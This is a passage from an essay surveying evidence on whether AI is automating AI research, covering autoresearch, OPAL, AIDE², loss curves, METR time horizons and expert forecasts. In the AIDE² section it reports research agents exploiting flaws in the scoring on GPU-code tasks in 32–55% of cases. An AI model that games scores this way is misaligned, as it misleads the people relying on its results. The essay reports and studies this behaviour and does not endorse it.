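InnovationEval has compared AI with only one human paper so far, and a published success is a demanding standard. Most human researchers given the same problem and budget would probably have fallen short of SDPO too. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

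### Autoresearch

Some systems already carry out most of the research cycle without human intervention. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released one of the best known, autoresearch, in March 2026. A person writes the instructions and decides how to measure success. An agent then edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the predictions have improved, and otherwise discards it and tries another.

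Karpathy started from training code that he had already tuned by hand and thought was in good shape. In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a useful but modest saving of 11%.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) cites Karpathy's autoresearch as an example of the simplest approach, in which an agent repeatedly edits one thing and keeps any change that raises the score. Autoresearch produces better training code but doesn't change the agent that writes it.

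### Reactive Optimizers

Bai and colleagues built OPAL, an agent run on Claude Opus 5.5 that rewrites a model's optimizer within a single training run. It judges results and decides what to do next while the model is still learning.

They began with a language model of 162 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. People had already competed to find the best training recipes for it. To create problems that nobody had tuned for, they trained it on Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text, or used a quarter of the usual batch size. In each case OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the competition, including versions of Adam and Muon. They then tried it on another small language model and on image generators. In the table, FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, and guidance is a technique for making generated images sharper.

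| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Standard recipe | OPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic text, official recipe | Bits per sentence | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Amharic text, tuned learning rate | Bits per sentence | 80.89 | 80.73 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1 images, with guidance | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
| LightningDiT-XL/1 images, without guidance | FID | 5.15 | 4.33 |
| RAEv2-B images | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

On Amharic, OPAL improved the score by 2.37 bits in one run when it started from the official recipe. Trying different learning rates, which control the size of the training steps, improved it by 2.59 bits without any agent. When OPAL started from the tuned recipe, it added only another 0.16 bits. So it mainly spared people the trial and error of tuning, which helps a lot if a training run is too expensive to repeat.

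Bai and colleagues designed OPAL to start each run without anything it learned in earlier ones. If it discovers a good way to recover from a sudden jump in the error, it has to discover it again in the next run. A laboratory could easily let it keep notes between runs, but the published gains do not accumulate from one run to the next.

### AIDE²

Weco, a company that develops AI research agents, had one agent improve another. Srikanth and colleagues, who all work there, call the system AIDE². They have an obvious interest in good results, since Weco sells similar technology and the human-built agent in their comparisons is Weco's own.

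AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve pieces of code within a fixed budget, on tasks that include training models, solving programming puzzles and improving other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code after reading its results. The system tests the new version on the same tasks and keeps it only if its average score rises. The scores come from data that the research agent can't see while it works, which makes cheating harder.

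Only the software around the language model changed, such as its instructions, memory and way of choosing what to try next. The inner agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more complete runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco product, so well over half of the gain was catching up with what human engineers had already achieved.

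Part of the rise could also be luck. Grades vary from run to run, and a system that always keeps the highest grade will tend to keep some that were high by chance. To check this, Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. It matched or beat the production agent on all of them, including one on weather forecasting, a subject unlike anything in the original tasks. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, although the weather result comes from one task that each agent attempted three times.

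Some of the accepted changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at every step. The final agent kept several approaches going at once and read a short summary of its history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. Other changes did nothing, such as a rule against choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed that rule, they found it had never altered a choice.

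The final agent also cheated less. On 38 test cases involving code for graphics chips, it exploited flaws in the scoring 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the production agent. This is a welcome surprise because nobody had selected for honesty, but the final agent cheated in only three fewer cases than the production agent.

### Whether the gains carry over

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) offers a useful way to check whether an experiment's gains carry over to the next round. It distinguishes between what an agent produces, the software that runs the agent, and whatever rewrites that software. A human team did the rewriting in this campaign, which concerned computer models of living cells, whereas in full recursive self-improvement the system does it itself.

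| Experiment | What the AI improves | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A solution to a set problem | Nothing |
| InnovationEval | A method for training models | Nothing |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | Better code, but the same agent |
| Reactive Optimizers | The optimizer in one training run | Nothing |
| AIDE², main run | The code of a research agent | A better agent, which the same human-built agent goes on rewriting |

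AIDE² comes closest to recursive self-improvement, but its main run was less recursive than the paper's title suggests. Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, and the agents it improved never replaced it. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. They showed no sign of becoming more frequent, and there was no reason to expect that, since the agent proposing them did not improve. The production agent's eight days of work also depended on the two years people had spent building it.

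Srikanth and colleagues then ran their most important experiment, which they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and put it in charge of the rewriting. They ran this version three times for 50 steps, and the production agent three times from the same starting point. If the improved agent had been clearly better at improving agents, the loop would have met at least one condition for acceleration.

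The average final grade was about the same with the improved agent in charge (0.780) as with the production agent (0.782). The improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which may mean it worked faster, but three runs of each are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would cost too much. Still, the improved agent could do the job about as well as the one people had built, so a second round is possible.

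A laboratory can also carry gains forward by using its agents' discoveries to train a better model and then running the agents on that model. None of these experiments tested this. Weco kept the same models throughout, and there is a limit to how much the software around a fixed model can improve. The next model would bring new abilities, but building it would take much longer than eight days and cost far more.

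Jaffe and Sherburn made a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI was not yet improving fast enough to keep its own progress going, but they had left out better taste in choosing experiments. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is equivalent to about 15% more useful experimental compute per point:

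$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151$$

If real laboratories saw the same gain, and AI ran all their experiments and did all the research, software progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. But the calculation extrapolates from small tasks on one chip to some of the largest computing projects in the world. It also depends heavily on AI replacing human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30% of the budget.

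## Whether AI progress has measurably sped up

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. The companies' figures for how much of the work AI does and how much code it writes can't show whether this is happening, because a laboratory could hand much of its research to AI without progressing any faster. Progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as a company opening a large data center. In November 2026, OpenAI published an unusually direct measurement of the pace of progress.

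### OpenAI's loss record

A company first trains a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces the base model. The company then trains the model to solve problems, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen.

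Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the correct one, "chocolate". If $p_i$ is the probability it gives the correct token at position $i$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

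A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gives the correct token a probability of one half, and 0 if it gives it a probability of 1. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss at every token.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It started to fall with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

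### METR's analysis

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the pretraining loss of 13 models by release date and fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

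Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it.

The figure of seven is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier slope is close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.039 a year instead of 0.022, the recent slope would be only four times as steep as the earlier one.

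GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, complicates the earlier trend because it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI had therefore already reached that loss with a bigger model, and part of the fall in 2026 only brought its main line of models back to the same level.

Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024 and may not have corrected the figures for the change. Suppose a model's errors on a piece of code add up to 500. If the old tokenizer cuts the code into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.5. If the new one cuts it into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.526. That difference is larger than a typical year's progress before 2026. Spread over three years, it would raise the earlier slope to about 0.03 and cut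 METR's ratio to about five. But a change made in 2024 can't explain why loss fell so steeply two years later.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Every model was tested on the same sample, so an unlucky choice of files would affect all of them to some extent.

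### Why a faster fall is surprising

Loss usually follows a scaling law, a formula that relates it to the amount of compute used in training:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is compute, and $E$ is the loss that no model could remove, because some text is unpredictable. The rest, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the reducible loss. The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the type of model and the text.

If $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which removes 11% of it. Each further tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, so the second removes 9.7% of the original amount and the third removes 8.6%. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute. A company that increases its compute by the same factor every year should therefore see its loss fall a little more slowly each year, rather than several times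 faster.

Better algorithms and data act like extra compute, so the formula also shows how much effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) the new slope would require. If the reducible loss is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, a fall of 0.022 in a year needs about 1.6 times as much effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 needs about 30 times as much. A company could achieve the larger increase without AI systems doing research, for example by using ten times the chips on software three times as efficient. But the result depends heavily on the constants. If the reducible loss is only 0.5, the 0.156 fall needs about 1,800 times as much effective compute, which is hard to believe came from chips and ordinary research alone.

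OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the drop in loss came from bigger training runs.

### What could have caused it

*gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts (gw, 2026), argues that more compute and a backlog of human research should be the default explanation for the apparent speedup in AI progress. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems around then, it could have applied those two years of ideas together and used computing power that it had not yet been able to put into pretraining. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outside estimates put the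 largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for another large run.

Better data may also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by OpenAI's standards, and the benchmarks were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. But a much better dataset could plausibly give a laboratory a sudden drop in loss.

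The test text is a particular problem because it is all code. If OpenAI put more code into its training data, its models would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. The sample's age also matters, because if OpenAI's models had helped to write it, newer models that produce similar code might predict it more easily. Keeping the exact files out of training would not prevent this, and it would not keep out similar code from elsewhere in the company.

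AI-driven research is unlikely to have started the fall. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February 2026, so OpenAI must have pretrained its base model earlier, probably in 2025. Even in February, Claude was leading less than 1% of the R&D at Anthropic, and there is no sign that OpenAI was far ahead. AI could have contributed more to GPT-6.2, since OpenAI's agents improved a great deal between the two models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think the burst has already happened.

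Other evidence for an AI effect is mixed. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from earlier in 2026, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. METR found a larger effect inside Anthropic by October, but said that much of the evidence it saw there had several plausible interpretations.

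The causes can overlap. An AI agent might find the better data, or a human discovery might depend on thousands of experiments that agents ran. Still, each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Loss follows the old scaling law once compute is taken into account | Training compute for each model |
| New data | An old training recipe also does much better on the new data | Old and new recipes, each run on old and new data |
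| A human discovery | One large drop, then a return to the old slope | Dated records of each change and who proposed it |
| Choice of test text | A much smaller fall on other material | Loss on prose, and on code written before 2022 |
| AI-driven research | Efficiency gains that grow as AI does more of the research | Gains from AI-led projects, compared with similar projects that people led |

OpenAI could produce most of this quickly. The third row may take time, because it is hard to tell from a few models released within a year whether loss has dropped once or started falling faster permanently.

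### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan published a matching record for Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Anthropic used its own text and units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's account, because the company that hadn't stalled sped up less. Anthropic's record also makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of text explains the whole effect.

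Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on limits to loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The last two objections hardly affect the figures already published, since OpenAI trained those models before it proposed any limit, but later figures would be harder to trust if companies were trying to stay within one.

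The first objection is more damaging. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference equals almost five doublings of software efficiency under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

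OpenAI therefore kept improving its models during its flat years, mainly by means other than pretraining, and then began making rapid gains in pretraining again. A sevenfold change in one source of progress could accompany a much smaller change in total progress.

### Benchmark scores

Broader measures of capability do not show a similar break in early 2026. Epoch AI's table of record scores on its index lists o3 at about 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex at about 156 in February 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the record at 166 by October. The record therefore rose nine points in just under ten months, then ten points in about eight. Progress may have been about a third faster in the second period, but Epoch AI sometimes recalculates the index, which can move a score by about a point.

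On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. Models also differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to think for longer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same, and the researchers think OpenAI's models have differed in how much they relied on it and how much on lower loss. The explanation is plausible and fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

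Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Separate trends for reasoning models and older models fit best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as older ones. AI agents could do little research in 2024, so AI improving AI is a poor explanation for the speed-up that year.

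In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. Some people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but nostalgebraist suggests it may simply be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. If agents had also doubled the pace, we would expect a second acceleration at one of the companies, but each shows only one. The data are sparse, though, and an effect much smaller than a doubling would be easy to miss.

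### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's best-known measure expresses progress in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, by how long a human expert takes, on which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR gives agents many tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of roughly this form:

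$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at two hours and $k$ at 1, a model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

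The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for that set of tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that added much longer tasks. The last value comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

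| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | Not reported |

The horizon now doubles about every 110 days. In January, METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. So the horizon is growing faster than it was a few years ago, but there is no sign of another jump in 2026. A sevenfold acceleration from the post-2023 rate would mean a doubling every 19 days.

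The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

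The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the earlier speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025. That could account for some of the faster growth around 2024, but not for the similar change in Epoch AI's index.

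Software can check the answers to all these tasks, which is often not true of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. However, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

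OpenAI's data on tasks that its own employees assign suggest slower progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with an extrapolation from benchmarks, which implied that by 1 September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The estimate may be low partly because some of the tasks are impossible as written. If a fifth of even the shortest tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80%. But impossible tasks don't easily explain why the length of internal tasks that models could do also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October, when OpenAI's loss was falling fastest.

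## What researchers and other forecasters expect

Most people who build or study AI systems expect AI to do more and more AI research. But most forecasters who have put a probability on full automation expect it after Ba's deadline of February 2027.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, about five months before Ba's post. Seven had written papers on AI-assisted research or on the case for or against an intelligence explosion, and eight came from relevant conference workshops. Field found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking participants to recommend people, including some who might disagree with them.

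Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and nine were at universities. xAI counted as a leading company, but Field and colleagues don't name it among the employers.

Seventeen participants expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. These stages closely match the assisted, directed and closed readings of Ba's forecast.

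Participants in Field's (2026) study, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, agreed much less about timing. Field did not ask everyone for a date, so the study has no average forecast to compare with Ba's forecast of twelve months. Of the participants, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human researchers, out of 21 who addressed the question. Others thought AI would first need a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Sixteen doubted at some point that the improvements would compound, though only one or two dismissed recursive self-improvement as impossible.

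Participants also named events that would show automation was getting close. Later results bear on several of them:

| Milestone | Who suggested it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Scientist at a leading AI company | Reached, by METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra |
| AI judges research ideas well, even in a new area | Scientist at a big technology company | Partly reached: Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments on TasteVal, where it could see its scores |
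| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Scientist at a nonprofit | Not reached at Anthropic, where METR found progress on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast |
| AI invents a new method for refining models after pretraining and shows that it works on a large one | PhD student | Not reached on InnovationEval, where the best model without access to the human method achieved 35% of the human gain |

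The scientist who suggested the 40-hour milestone thought it was perhaps five doublings away, at about four months each, which would have put it in spring 2027. Agents reached it several months earlier. But with a 50% success rate, results can still vary widely from task to task. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) cites METR's rule of thumb that agents always complete about a third of such tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. A company can retry the tasks on which agents sometimes succeed, but it still needs people for the ones agents never complete.

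Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Suppose models are three years away from being able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If automated research cut that to six months, governments would have a sixth of the time to prepare. Participants in 17 interviews worried that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Six feared that whoever automated research first would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

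The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk about it. The share of all those invited who held the concern could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 who did not take part shared it, to 97%, if all of them did. A program that trains AI safety researchers also funded the work, and Claude sorted participants into the categories used in the paper's charts. Interviews like these are useful for learning which arguments persuade researchers, but not for estimating how many researchers each argument persuades.

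Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched AI pass one supposed limit after another. Skeptics pointed out that these companies attract believers and have investors to impress. One professor described an opposite bias in universities, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Ba, a University of Toronto professor who had run research at xAI, had worked in both settings, but his forecast sounds much more like the company researchers' views.

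By August 2026, according to Field, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". That is a far larger group than 25, but "could be close" is a very weak claim.

### The CSET workshop

Participants in the July 2025 workshop held by CSET, the Georgetown center, were similarly divided. According to Toner and colleagues, those with strong views expected either rapid progress toward very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much sooner. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

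One idea is that AI works through a fixed list of research tasks. Progress may then accelerate explosively, peter out or stall on the few tasks that AI can't do. Another idea is that the list keeps growing, because people discover that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet handle. If so, Claude could keep improving while its share of the work at Anthropic stayed near 26%.

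New evidence may not settle the argument, because each side can interpret it to fit its own view. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress may see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress may blame poor software tools that developers can soon fix. Similarly, the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's work could be the start of a steep trend, or it could mean that Anthropic handed over the easiest tasks first.

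Participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought that AI able to do such research would soon be good at almost everything. Others thought it would need a lot of new data, and slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, a self-improvement loop could start inside a laboratory and have little visible effect outside it for some time, which is relevant to Ba's claim that 2026 would be so consequential.

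There was more agreement about which indicators to watch. Toner and colleagues marked three as both especially valuable and feasible to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. METR's time horizons, OpenAI's loss record and METR's interviews at Anthropic now provide some data on each. The workshop report also proposes tracking the size of the tasks staff hand over to AI, how companies divide their research budgets, how far their internal models are ahead of public ones, and whom they hire. Hiring may be a late signal, because a company could keep employing researchers well after it stopped relying on them.

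Toner and colleagues proposed testing AI research ability at successive levels: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing new experiments, and directing a whole research program. They knew of no benchmarks for proposing or directing research. TasteVal and InnovationEval now test parts of proposing research, and the best models already outscore the experts on TasteVal. Directing a research program remains much harder to test.

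### What is already happening and what is missing

Some disagreements about recursive self-improvement are mostly about what the term means. Transformer reported in March 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had called it a present phenomenon, but he meant this only in the broadest sense. His claim is consistent with Anthropic's statement in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived.

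John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in September that for years people had used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said experiments in having AI train and improve new systems, such as Andrej Karpathy's, had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

In October, Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions among the models' TasteVal solutions, which supports Thickstun's earlier point about creative leaps. But METR found that same month that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which suggests that many unoriginal improvements can add up to a substantial gain.

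Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told the same reporters he thought Anthropic's figures showed AI research getting "closer and closer to fully autonomous". He said that pursuing this was probably the worst idea in human history. His main argument is that AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. The trend toward autonomy is clear enough, but Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in August, and faster thinking helps less when researchers are waiting for chips.

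*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reports a June conversation with Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, shortly before he joined OpenAI. Yang said that AI could not yet break a broad goal into research tasks by itself or judge its own results well enough, and he considered verification the main gap. Later evidence mostly supports his view. Hiding the score roughly halved one model's efficiency on TasteVal, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery at Epoch AI.

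Dean Ball also left judgment to people when he imagined a brilliant scientist directing an army of automated junior researchers. TasteVal suggests that AI is quickly acquiring some of this judgment, though people chose the problems. It is weaker evidence against Nathan Lambert's complaint that agents are good only at improving a single score, because its agents had a single score to improve.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and need only refinement. He told Schlak in July that self-improving AI was about where image generation had been a decade earlier, a few years before it became startlingly good. Clune has a commercial interest in the idea because he cofounded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that raised more than $650 million to build such a system. Even so, he put the chance of self-improving AI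 at only about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecast dates are worth comparing only when the forecasts are about roughly the same event. Clune's forecast and three others are about something close to a closed loop.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, made the forecast with the deadline nearest to Ba's. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI R&D by the end of the year, with "no humans necessary". She repeated the figure in early March in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), after deciding that her software forecasts had been far too cautious. She had expected models to reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and now guessed more than 100 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a work week, falls between the two. Cotra still thought full automation would need surprising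 progress in judgment and creativity, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out.

In April, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, to about 26%. He counts research as fully automated if firing all the human researchers would slow it by only about 5%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he described agents that did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on large software projects. On a hard AI research task they made only about a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from matching top experts' research taste. TasteVal's results show that it happened sooner for small problems with clear scores, so he might well give a higher probability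 of full automation now.

Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark was more confident in May, putting the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Clark thinks that most AI progress comes from unglamorous engineering and that AI can increasingly do this work from start to finish, according to daily.dev's summary of his essay, *Import AI 455*.

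These forecasts cover different periods, but a rough conversion is possible. If a forecaster gives a probability $p$ over $T$ months, and the event is equally likely to happen in each month that it has not happened yet, the probability over $t$ months is

$$1-(1-p)^{t/T}$$

Clark's 60% over about 31 months becomes $1-0.4^{9/31}$, or about 23%, over the nine months to Ba's deadline.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Implied chance by 10 February 2027 |
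|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | March 2026 | 10% by the end of 2026 | 11% |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | 26% by the end of 2028 | 9% |
| Clark | May 2026 | More than 60% by the end of 2028 | At least 23% |
| Clune | July 2026 | About 10% by July 2028 | 3% |

The conversion probably gives too much weight to the early months, since full automation should become more likely as AI improves. Even so, all four estimates are well below the better-than-even odds that "likely" implies. They aren't fully independent, because Greenblatt used one of Cotra's definitions and compared his dates with hers. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher also falls well after Ba's deadline.

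### Forecasts of other events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group published a simple way to calculate the date, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that companies would need a twentyfold speed-up to prefer AI to their programmers. That takes

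$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

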